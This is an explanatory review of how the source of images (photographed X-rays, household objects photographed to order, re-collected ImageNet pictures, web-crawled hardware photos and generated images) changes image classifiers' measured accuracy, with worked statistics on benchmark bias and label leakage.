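The next study, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, tested eight entries on the 668 photographed X-rays and used a measure of yes-or-no answers, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ the numbers of wrong ones, then

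$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It is 1 when every answer is right, 0 when the answers are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every answer is wrong. Unlike with accuracy, a classifier can't score well by always answering "no" when a finding is rare.

All eight entries did significantly worse on the photographs. Their average MCC fell by 0.036 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.048), though the exact size of the drop is a little uncertain. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same eight entries and X-rays, gives 0.036 in the text but 0.029 in a table. In the later paper, the drops for the five separate findings average 0.028.

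This result is compatible with the smaller loss in CheXpedition. The AUCs that CheXternal lists for each finding average 0.925 on the originals and 0.917 on the photographs, almost the same as in CheXpedition. Unlike AUC, MCC depends on the cut-off at which a score becomes a "yes", so if photographing an X-ray shifts all of a classifier's scores, some answers will flip even though the ranking stays the same. However, the two studies aren't independent, because they used the same competition, the same patients' X-rays and probably many of the same entries.

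### Enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs

The table gives the average MCC of the eight entries for each finding. The last column is for three radiologists, who read the original X-rays:

| Finding | Entries, originals | Entries, photographs | Drop (95% interval) | Radiologists, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.063 (0.036 to 0.084) | 0.566 |
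| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.049 (0.020 to 0.070) | 0.671 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.020 (−0.011 to 0.047) | 0.359 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.012 (−0.016 to 0.041) | 0.548 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.550 | 0.556 | −0.006 (−0.039 to 0.033) | 0.507 |
| Reported average | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.036 (0.024 to 0.048) | 0.568 |

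Classifier performance dropped most for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, and the papers don't explain why. The heart is one of the largest shapes in a chest X-ray, so a loss of fine detail is probably not the whole reason.

On the original files, the entries were about as good as the radiologists. On photographs, three of the eight were significantly worse than the radiologists on average, and the other five were not significantly different. Seven were worse at detecting pleural effusion, but the entries had already been worse than the radiologists at this on the original files. The radiologists never read the photographs, so we can't tell whether their performance would have dropped as much.

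### Other photographs, larger losses

Kuo and colleagues found a much larger drop. They trained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR, the collection from Boston, and had three people use eight phones to photograph its test X-rays on eight monitors. The average AUC over six findings fell from 0.86 on the original files to 0.77 on the photographs. When they repeated the test with X-rays from CheXpert, the average fell from 0.75 to 0.67.

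The findings most affected were also different. On the Boston X-rays, performance fell most for atelectasis, from 0.81 to 0.64, and least for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. So the pattern in CheXternal probably reflects its particular classifiers and photographs more than how hard each finding is to recognise in a photograph.

A newer model also lost more than the competition entries. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VisionCAD*, used Ark+, which they describe as the state of the art for chest X-rays. They wanted a camera worn on a radiologist's head to read the monitor without connecting to the hospital's systems. The camera captured the whole monitor from 50–60 cm away, so the X-ray filled only part of the frame. On 811 images from MIMIC-CXR, the average AUC over 14 conditions fell from 0.799 to 0.728.

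By contrast, *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (Ridhi, Robert and colleagues, 2024) found a small loss with printed films. The researchers tested qXR, a commercial program for detecting signs of tuberculosis, on 1,278 X-rays from a screening project in Bihar, India. Health workers had photographed the films on a light box in a dark room, following instructions to turn off the flash and hold the phone parallel to the film. Several of the researchers work for Qure.ai, which makes the program.

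| Test | What the camera photographed | Classifier | AUC, originals | AUC, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, CheXpert | monitor | ten competition entries | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Ridhi and colleagues, Bihar | printed film | qXR | 0.951 | 0.937 |
| Li and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | monitor | Ark+ | 0.799 | 0.728 |
| Kuo and colleagues, CheXpert | several monitors | DenseNet-121 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
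| Kuo and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | several monitors | DenseNet-121 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The loss in Bihar depends partly on which radiologists' opinions are treated as correct. The AUCs in the table use the majority opinion of radiologists who read the digital files. When Ridhi and colleagues used the radiologists' opinions on the photographs instead, qXR did slightly better on the photographs (0.952) than on the files (0.948). They concluded that the program's output did not differ significantly between the two, which is weaker than showing that it was the same. For X-rays without signs of tuberculosis, the 95% interval for the loss in agreement reached 5.9 points, above the 5 points they had set as a difference that would matter to doctors.

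The averages also hide changes in both directions, as they did when five phones photographed the same household objects on a screen. qXR's result changed for 121 of the 1,278 X-rays, 57 from positive to negative and 64 from negative to positive. One radiologist gave the same answer for the file and the photograph in 93% of cases and another in only 76%, although some of their answers would probably have changed even if they had read the same file twice.

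### Why the competition entries lost so little

All of these tests used the same X-rays in their original and photographed forms, so differences in patients, disease severity or labelling can't account for any of the loss. Such differences could have contributed to the loss when researchers tested COVID-19 classifiers in Leeds. The photographers also treated X-rays with and without disease alike, so the recapture was unrelated to the diagnosis, unlike the image source in the datasets built from journal figures.

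These two design features remove major causes of failure, but the tests with larger losses also had both features, so they can't explain why the competition entries lost less than Ark+ or Kuo's network.

Because the photographs are of the same X-rays as the files, a chest drain or side marker in the original is usually still visible in the photograph. A classifier that relied on such shortcuts could do almost as well on the photographs as on the files, so a small loss in performance doesn't show whether the classifier used the lungs.

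The entries' quality may have helped. Each was an ensemble that combined the answers of 8 to 32 networks, and an artefact that causes an error in one network may not affect the others. The eight entries in CheXternal also did well on 420 X-rays from another American hospital, where none was significantly worse than the radiologists. But none of the studies compared an ensemble with its individual networks on the same photographs, and the loss with Ark+ suggests that being among the best models on original files isn't enough.

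Kuo and colleagues think the photographs themselves made a difference, because the earlier tests relied on a single physician, while their own used several people and many devices. Their evidence that the device matters is fairly good. When one physician photographed 202 X-rays with ten different setups, the network scored the same X-ray inconsistently, with an intraclass correlation between 0.39 and 0.77 (1 would mean perfect agreement).

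The evidence on users is weaker. Nine medical residents photographed the CheXpert test X-rays with their own phones and monitors. Their only instruction was to imagine sending the pictures to a radiologist. The network's average AUC was 0.70 on their photographs, slightly better than the 0.67 on the photographs taken for the main test.

Kuo and colleagues report that they also found only a minor loss when they tested a network internally on the five findings from the competition. They can't mean the network trained on the Boston X-rays, which lost about 0.10 on those findings. They probably mean another network that they trained and tested on CheXpert. If so, a single network can also perform well on photographs of CheXpert X-rays, and the small losses may be due more to the collection than to the use of ensembles. The published comparisons change the classifier, the X-rays and the photography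 together, so they can't separate these possibilities.

### Training on photographs

Photographing hundreds of thousands of X-rays for training would take a long time, so Kuo and colleagues simulated the photographs. They wrote functions for eight effects, including overexposure, motion blur, moiré and compression, and applied them in the order in which they arise between the monitor and the finished file. They then adjusted the strength of the effects until the results resembled 175 real photographs, and trained a new network on altered versions of the Boston X-rays. These are the average AUCs on photographs of CheXpert X-rays, where the original network had scored 0.75 on the files:

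| Training | AUC on photographs |
|---|---|
| Original files | 0.67 |
| Original files, then 1,759 real photographs | 0.71 |
| 1,759 real photographs only | 0.59 |
| Simulated photographs | 0.75 |

Training on the simulated photographs raised the AUC on photographs of the Boston X-rays from 0.77 to 0.84, close to the 0.86 on the original files. The network's scores also became more consistent across the ten setups, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 to 0.93.

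There were nearly 500,000 simulated photographs, so this result doesn't show that they are better than real ones. It does show that simulation can work, whereas training with strong digital distortions had not improved accuracy on the recaptured pictures in ImageNet-ES. Kuo and colleagues may have succeeded because they matched their distortions to real photographs of the kind they were testing.

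*Interpretation of smartphone-captured radiographs utilizing a deep learning-based approach* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports a poor result from training on CheXphoto. The system cropped each photograph to the X-ray, then classified it with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its average AUC on the validation set was 0.684. The researchers did not test it on the original files, so the photographs may not be the cause. The training set was about a twentieth the size of CheXpert, and the researchers randomly turned X-rays upside down during training, which is unlikely to help with pictures that are always upright. They also report almost no false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with such a low AUC.

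Li and colleagues restored the photographs instead of changing the classifier. They trained a restoration network on 22,975 pairs of medical images, each an original and a photograph of it on a monitor. On MIMIC-CXR, Ark+'s AUC fell from 0.799 on the originals to 0.728 on the photographs, and restoration raised it to 0.788. On two other sets of chest X-rays and one of knees, restored photographs scored 0.3 to 1.9 points below the originals on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Performance still dropped more for subtle findings than for others. The training and test photographs came from the same kind of camera and monitor, so the restoration might work less well with other equipment.

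A photograph sent to a colleague is also compressed by the messaging app. In *CheXwhatsApp*, Antony, Porana and colleagues (2025) studied this compression without photography, using 141,804 pairs of X-ray files, each with an original and a version compressed by WhatsApp. Compression made classifiers' predictions less stable, but training on the pairs made them more stable.

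## Household objects photographed for the test

The X-ray studies varied how people captured the same subject. But an image's provenance also includes the reason somebody took it. The photo-sharing sites and search engines that supplied ImageNet mostly hold pictures that people wanted others to see. These tend to show objects upright and in their usual places. Few people post a photograph of a kettle lying on its side on a bed, so a classifier trained and tested on web photographs may never have to recognise a kettle in that position.

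### Photographs made to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes, and took no images from the web. A phone app offered each worker ten kinds of object, and the worker picked one they had or asked for ten more. The app described the object in a few words but almost never showed a picture of it, so that workers wouldn't look for a typical example.

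The app then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, showed the worker how to turn the object and stayed on screen while the worker took the photograph. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

The researchers collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. These show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. The collection is only for testing, and its licence forbids training on it. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, which makes it easier to check whether a copy has ended up in a training set.

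About 23% of the submitted pictures were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object. Barbu and colleagues threw these out because classifiers classified them very easily, but give no figures. The workers had probably searched for the object online and photographed a typical web picture of it. If so, the result fits the television experiment, in which classifiers lost little accuracy on well-exposed photographs of a screen. An image of an image can be easier to classify than a direct photograph if the picture on the screen is of a familiar kind.

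Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). The networks scored 40–45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. In a small trial, seven people scored about 95%, but their task was to say which objects were in the scene, which is easier than guessing the one label given to each picture.

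### How much the rooms and angles explain

The researchers assigned rooms, viewpoints and rotations at random to learn what causes the drop in accuracy. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracies across classes for the best room, the second-best room and so on. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for the best rooms than for the worst. The gap was also about 15 points for viewpoints, and 20 for rotations. Barbu and colleagues concluded that these conditions account for much of the drop, since keeping only the favourable ones mostly restored the accuracy seen on ImageNet.

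However, ranking before averaging creates a gap even if the room makes no difference. The shared classes have about 164 pictures each, or 41 per room. If a network is right on 29% of the pictures in every room, its measured accuracy in each room will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.07.$$

The best of four such scores beats the worst by about two standard deviations on average, or almost 15 points. The true figure is a little lower because some classes are much easier than others, but chance could still account for most of the reported gap between rooms. Chance would also produce about 10 of the 15 points between the three viewpoints. Ranking the rooms on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the effect of chance. Rooms and angles may well matter, but the published breakdown is poor evidence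 of how much.

The researchers also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 45% with 16 pictures per class, but only to 50% with 64. Part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet therefore came from how the network mapped its features to class names. The rest probably came from the features, which this retraining did not change.

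### Cropping to the object

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the pictures show several objects, whereas networks trained on ImageNet learn to label one object per picture. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

Accuracy was 20–30 points higher on the cropped pictures than on the whole ones. Accuracy on bananas rose even more, from 26.9% to 70.3%. But Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than those in the original paper, whose code was not yet available, so the two studies had probably prepared the pictures differently. Measured against the original scores, cropping recovered only 10–15 of the 40–45 points lost.

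Borji then supposed that cropping would help the original code as much as it had helped the new code. Even a gain of 30 points would leave a gap of at least 15. This is a guess at the best case, but *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) confirms that cropping helps, reporting a solid improvement for its own networks with the same boxes.

The cropped comparison also favours the classifiers. Cropping locates the object for them, while the ImageNet scores used for comparison come from uncropped pictures, some of which are also cluttered. Borji suspected that ObjectNet was more cluttered than ImageNet but did not count the objects. According to Barbu and colleagues, most of the objects in ObjectNet are near the centre and hardly hidden.

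Some of the remaining gap comes from problems in the dataset. While drawing the boxes, Borji found a few wrong labels, objects that even a person would struggle to recognise, and classes that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels, dishrags and bed sheets. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note these problems in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, but still consider the loss of accuracy on ObjectNet real and substantial.

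### Scores since 2019

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which were designed or trained to be more robust. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ObjectNet closely ($r^2 = 0.95$), and the robustness methods mostly failed to raise classifiers above that trend. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several test sets of natural photographs, and it didn't always work. One network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

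CLIP is a clearer exception to the trend. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, scores 64.4% on ImageNet and 54.7% on ObjectNet. Larger versions probably score higher on ObjectNet. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet but only 29% on ObjectNet. The two networks may have chosen from different lists of names, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Renditions in CLIP's training data probably don't explain its lead, because a CLIP model trained only on photographs kept its advantage on ObjectNet.

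The same paper reports what happened when its researchers trained this CLIP model further on CC12M, the collection of captioned web images. They tried three training methods:

| Test set | Original CLIP | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.4% | 65.3–66.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 57.8% | 58.8–60.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.5% | 76.0–77.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 44.2% | 47.2–49.0% |
| ObjectNet | 54.7% | 51.0–51.6% |

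Accuracy rose on all four of these web-collected sets and fell on the one photographed for the test. Accuracy may have fallen there because CC12M is much smaller than CLIP's original training data and contains fewer unusual pictures of household objects. Testing on the web-collected sets alone would have suggested that the model had simply improved.

### ImageNet collected a second time

ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in who took the pictures, where and why they took them, and how the pictures were labeled. Results on a test set made in almost the same way as ImageNet help show how much of the drop comes from these differences.

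For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process used to collect ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. At least ten workers judged whether each picture showed a given object, and the share who said it did is the picture's selection frequency. Workers also judged some of the original ImageNet pictures. The researchers then chose ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, so that the new set had a similar spread of selection frequencies to the original.

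On ImageNetV2, a new set of 10,000 pictures, classifiers lost an average of 11.8 percentage points in accuracy. PNASNet-5L fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain these drops, because it would move a score by only about one point on a set this size.

Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers probably scored lower on ImageNetV2 because its pictures were slightly harder, rather than because researchers had spent years tuning classifiers to the old test set. If tuning were the cause, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, since they had benefited from the most tuning. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2.

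To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they built two more test sets from the same candidates:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change from ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as ImageNet (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

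All three sets come from the same website, and the researchers checked their labels by hand. The 14-point range is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and similarly weak ones. Test sets from the same source can therefore give very different scores.

The first row was puzzling, though, because the ImageNet pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%, slightly below the 73% of ImageNetV2. The new pictures should therefore have been no harder.

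### Why matching the votes went wrong

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributed most of the drop in accuracy on the new pictures to noise in the workers' votes. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of workers who would select a picture, and the error affects old and new pictures differently.

Suppose there are two kinds of picture. Of all workers, 90% would select a clear picture and 60% an unclear one. ImageNet has already been through a filter, so 80% of its pictures are clear. Only 20% of the new candidates are. Ten workers vote on each picture. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and an unclear one 12.1% of the time. Among pictures with eight votes, the share that are clear is

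$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.121} \approx 0.86 \ \text{ in ImageNet,}$$

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.194}{0.2 \times 0.194 + 0.8 \times 0.121} \approx 0.29 \ \text{ among the candidates.}$$

So a new picture with eight votes is usually an unclear one that got more votes than usual by chance. The same happens, to varying degrees, at other vote counts. If the researchers match the two sets at every vote count, 54% of the pictures in the new set will be clear, compared with 80% in ImageNet. A classifier that is right on 85% of clear pictures and 55% of unclear ones will score 79% on ImageNet and 71% on the new set, even though its accuracy on each kind of picture is the same in both sets.

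The problem doesn't show in the votes already collected, because the researchers chose the new pictures so that those votes would match between the two sets. It would show in votes from a new group of workers, who on average would select the ImageNet pictures 84% of the time and the new pictures 76% of the time.

Engstrom and colleagues work through a smoother version, in which the true selection frequency $s$ can take any value. If it follows a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution among the candidates and a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution in ImageNet, then matching on $n$ votes gives a new set with the distribution

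$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{candidates}}(s).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten votes, it is as if 29% of the new set had come straight from the unfiltered candidates. With forty votes, that share falls to 9%, but no finite number of votes brings it to zero.

### How much of the drop was noise

Engstrom and colleagues then ran the fresh vote, with 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were less clear. Both averages were higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and hired only workers with a good record. But old and new pictures appeared in the same grids, so the change of workers shouldn't have favoured either set.

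The original votes also suggest that noise is the cause. When the researchers repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes, which gives a noisier estimate, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they chose pictures using some workers' votes and checked them against other workers' votes, the first group's votes overstated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

To correct the drop, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 pictures so that their selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. When they used the 40 votes directly, the drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still contain some noise, and two statistical methods for removing it gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points. They prefer the last estimate, which has a margin of 1.5 points either way. By that estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the way Recht and colleagues selected the pictures.

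The remaining drop in accuracy could have several causes. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of content, and the correction ignores this. ImageNet's pictures have also passed two rounds of judging, years apart, by people who may have understood the task differently, while the new pictures have passed only the second. Tuning to the old test set is also a possible cause again, because after the correction the newer classifiers no longer clearly lose less accuracy than the older ones. Each point gained on ImageNet now corresponds to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on ImageNetV2.

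The corrected drop also shows that the differences that Liu and He's network used to distinguish ImageNet from ImageNetV2 reduce the classifiers' accuracy only slightly, apart from those related to how clear the pictures are.

A picture got into ImageNet only if most of the workers who saw it recognised the object. ObjectNet's pictures were labelled with whatever object the photographer had been assigned, and checkers were told to reject only clear mistakes, so as not to favour easy pictures. Some of the 40–45 point drop may come from this missing filter rather than from strange rooms and angles. The ImageNetV2 experiments give no reason to think that selection explains all of it, since even the extreme choices there differed by only 14 points. Asking workers to vote on ObjectNet's pictures in the same way would help show how much it explains.

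### Catalogues, refurbishers and auctions

ImageNetV2 came from one website, but *E-Waste-Bench*, the November 2026 collection of data-centre hardware pictures, draws on well over a hundred, so it can be used to compare different kinds of site. Its makers wanted a classifier that could sort retired equipment into 24 kinds of part, such as hard drives and network cards, or answer "none". AI models labelled over 300,000 training pictures, and eight people labelled the test pictures.

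A ConvNeXt-T network trained on this collection was right on 64.3% of the test pictures:

| Kind of site | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product catalogue | 297 | 84.7% |
| Refurbishers | 689 | 79.8% |
| Sites the crawler found by itself | about 6,200 | 64.0% |
| Public archives | 2,388 | 59.7% |
| Marketplaces and auctions | 178 | 42.1% |

The lowest-scoring sites matter most for the intended use, because auction sellers photograph hardware much as it leaves a data centre. Parts may be in a pile, half hidden or partly taken apart. Accuracy across the whole test set was 67% for pictures the annotators called normal, 56% for partly hidden parts and 52% for parts seen from an unusual angle. On these figures, a site with only unusual angles would still score about 52%, so they do not fully explain an accuracy of 42%.

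Visible marks of a picture's source did much less damage. About one picture in nine has a reseller's name or web address printed across it, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The researchers painted over these marks in about 23,000 training pictures so that the network could not learn to use the seller's mark instead of the part itself. Accuracy was 62.5% on test pictures that still had the mark, compared with 64.6% on the rest.

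Another possible explanation is that the sites sell different things. The best classifier recognised 95% of processors but only 33% of backplanes, the boards that drives plug into. A site that sold mostly backplanes would score badly however good its photographs were. The researchers allowed for this when they grouped the test pictures by the number of training pictures from the same site. If $w_c$ is the share of a group's pictures that belong to class $c$, and $a_c$ is the accuracy on that class *outside* the group, then the group's mix of classes predicts an accuracy of

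$$\sum_c w_c\, a_c.$$

| Training pictures from the same site | Test pictures | Predicted from class mix | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 355 | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| 100–999 | 2,559 | 61.9% | 71.1% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 2,208 | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| 10,000 or more | 4,639 | 66.1% | 62.0% |

Accuracy on pictures from the most familiar sites was 4 points lower than predicted. It was higher than predicted only for the second group, which contains all the refurbishers' pictures. The researchers concluded that accuracy varies with the kind of site and not with the amount of training data from it.

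The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. Refurbishers supplied 689 of the 2,559 pictures in the second group. Without them, the group's accuracy would still be about 68%, so they explain only about a third of its 9-point surplus. The researchers also did not calculate a predicted accuracy for each kind of site, so the marketplace pictures may score low partly because of the parts they show, although a 22-point gap across 178 pictures is too large to be chance. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the kind of site from the amount of training data.

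### Copies of the test pictures

ObjectNet also avoids the duplicate pictures found in web collections. Shops reuse one another's photographs, so the same picture turns up on several sites, resized or with a new watermark. If one copy lands in the training set and another in the test set, a network can score well by remembering it. In the nine public e-waste collections that the researchers examined, 42% of the pictures were copies of others in the same collection. Three of the collections were largely versions of one another, so a network trained on one and tested on another would have been tested mostly on its training pictures.

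To find near-duplicates, the researchers reduced each picture to a 64-bit code that summarises its appearance. They grouped pictures whose codes differed from a central picture's code by at most 6 bits, and kept each group on one side of the split between training and test sets. If they had split the pictures at random, 75% of the test pictures would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

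The researchers then measured how much such leakage affects accuracy. They had held back near-duplicates of about 37% of the test pictures, and they added these to the training set and retrained the network. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against the human labels and by 3.0 points when measured against labels from the AI models. If the whole 3.0-point gain came from the pictures with near-duplicates, accuracy on those pictures rose by about 8 points.

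The difference comes from errors in the labels. Suppose the labelling model labels a network card as a RAID card, which controls a group of drives. It will probably make the same mistake on every copy of the photograph. A network that has memorized the training copy will then output "RAID card" for the test copy, which matches the model's label but not the human label.

The AI labels agreed with the human ones on only 66% of the test pictures. On the pictures with near-duplicates, the network scored 67.3% by the human labels without having seen the copies and 67.6% when it had seen them, a difference well within the range of chance. If the labels on the copies were also right about 66% of the time, even memorizing them perfectly would not have helped.

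AI-made test labels can also exaggerate the value of more training data. When the network was trained on 5% of the data, it scored about the same against the AI labels as against human labels. When it was trained on all of the data, it scored about 7 points higher against the AI labels, because it had learned to make the labelling model's mistakes. Measured against the human labels, a quarter of the data was enough to get most of the improvement.

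The researchers recommend keeping copies together whenever a model has labelled the test set. Test sets with human labels may also need this precaution. Leakage barely raised the human-judged score here because so many of the training labels were wrong. If people had labelled the training pictures accurately too, the classifier would usually have got the right answer by remembering a copy, and its score would have risen against both human and model labels.

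## Generated images beside photographs

The content of a generated image comes from other pictures, although the image usually does not repeat any one photograph the way a near-duplicate does, and no object was in front of a lens. A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from captioned images. During training, a program adds random noise to each image, and a network learns to remove the noise with the help of the caption. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt.

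Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) note in *Fake or JPEG?* that generators trained on JPEG files produce marks similar to those of JPEG compression. A generated image can therefore have these marks even if nobody ever saved it as a JPEG.

Some researchers use generated images in place of photographs to train object classifiers. Others train classifiers to tell the two apart.

### Aircraft from a generator and from its training set

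By the end of 2023, training on generated images had produced some impressive results. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) describes SynCLR, an encoder trained on 600 million generated images. After further training on ImageNet's photographs, its two versions reached 85.8% and 87.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, found part of this puzzling. The encoder appeared to outperform a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, but Stable Diffusion had itself learned from LAION-2B. Let $T$ be whatever there is to learn about a task, $D$ the generator's training data and $S$ the generated images. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

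$$I(T; S) \le I(T; D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generator can't supply facts about aircraft that its training data lacked. (A few may enter by another route, for example if a language model writes the prompts.)

Geng and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair because SynCLR's images were generated to suit particular tasks, whereas LAION-2B is a general collection. So they compared images generated for a task with real images chosen from LAION-2B for the same task.

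The researchers used five classification tasks: ImageNet's classes, textures, aircraft models, car models and flowers. For the generated sets, a language model wrote captions that mentioned each class, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned them into images. For the real sets, the researchers either searched LAION-2B's captions for the class names or used CLIP to find images and captions close to them in meaning. They removed copies of test images and kept the 30% of each class whose CLIP similarity to the class label was highest. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model on either the generated or the real images, at least three times for each amount of data.

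Generated images helped most with aircraft. To get the accuracies below, the researchers froze the fine-tuned encoder and trained a linear classifier on the task's own photographs:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on aircraft models |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved from LAION-2B | about 72% |
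| 139,000 retrieved from LAION-2B | 82.7% |

The model trained on generated images needed 500,000 of them to reach 72%, about 33 times as many as the 15,000 retrieved images the other model needed. Both results relied on a linear classifier with extra training on real aircraft. Without that training, the model trained on retrieved images did better, scoring 39.5% compared with 28.9%.

Training on retrieved images worked at least as well as training on the same number of generated ones on all five tasks. Generated images improved CLIP's accuracy on textures from 56.3% to 59.6%, but the gain shrank beyond 110,000 images. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, they lowered accuracy when the researchers used the fine-tuned model directly. Adding generated images to the full set of retrieved aircraft images also gave worse results than using the retrieved images alone.

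Retrieval could have gained an unfair advantage by finding copies of the tasks' own training photographs. When Geng and colleagues also removed close matches to those photographs, an average of 1.9% of the retrieved images, accuracy hardly changed. The CLIP model had already been trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images were probably not new to it. They helped by concentrating its training on the task.

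Retrieval only works if the collection contains suitable pictures and researchers have access to it. Geng and colleagues mention a medical study in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images. A classifier trained on the adapted generator's output did better than one trained on medical images from LAION. This is consistent with the inequality, because the adapted generator had learned from pictures that LAION lacked.

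### Wrong engines and blurred edges

Geng and colleagues attribute the poor results to artefacts in the generated images, such as blurred edges, and to incorrect details. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. The CLIP filter didn't reliably remove images with such mistakes. It gave three images of obviously wrong flutes scores of 0.263 to 0.285, although a score of 0.249 was enough to put a retrieved flute image in the top 30%.

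To separate the effects of artefacts from those of wrong details, the researchers added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled the amount of noise. Even a little of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft. On ImageNet, accuracy didn't drop much until the setting reached 0.5. At that level the aircraft still had the right engines, and training on them worked much better than training on fully generated aircraft. Above 0.6 the engines were wrong, but the altered photographs were still better training data than fully generated aircraft, perhaps because they kept the original composition.

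This test doesn't fully separate the two causes, because the generator redraws more of the picture when more noise is added. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) isolated one source of artefacts more cleanly in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. Many generators work on a compressed version of an image, which a decoder then turns back into pixels. The researchers compressed and decoded real ImageNet photographs this way, trained a ResNet-50 on the results and tested it on untouched photographs.

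Accuracy fell from 73.0% to between 69.7% and 70.6%, depending on the generator's decoder. When the network received only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37%. The decoder therefore damages fine texture, but an ordinary classifier can mostly rely on what remains. Training on fully generated images lowered accuracy by at least 27 points in the same study, so most of that loss must have other causes.

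### Adding generated images to photographs

Generated images have been more useful as a supplement to photographs than as a replacement. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's generator Imagen on ImageNet's training set and generated 1.2 million images with the same balance of classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on these images reached 69.24% accuracy, while one trained the same way on photographs reached 73.09%. With a longer training schedule, adding the generated images to the photographs raised accuracy from 76.39% to 78.17%.

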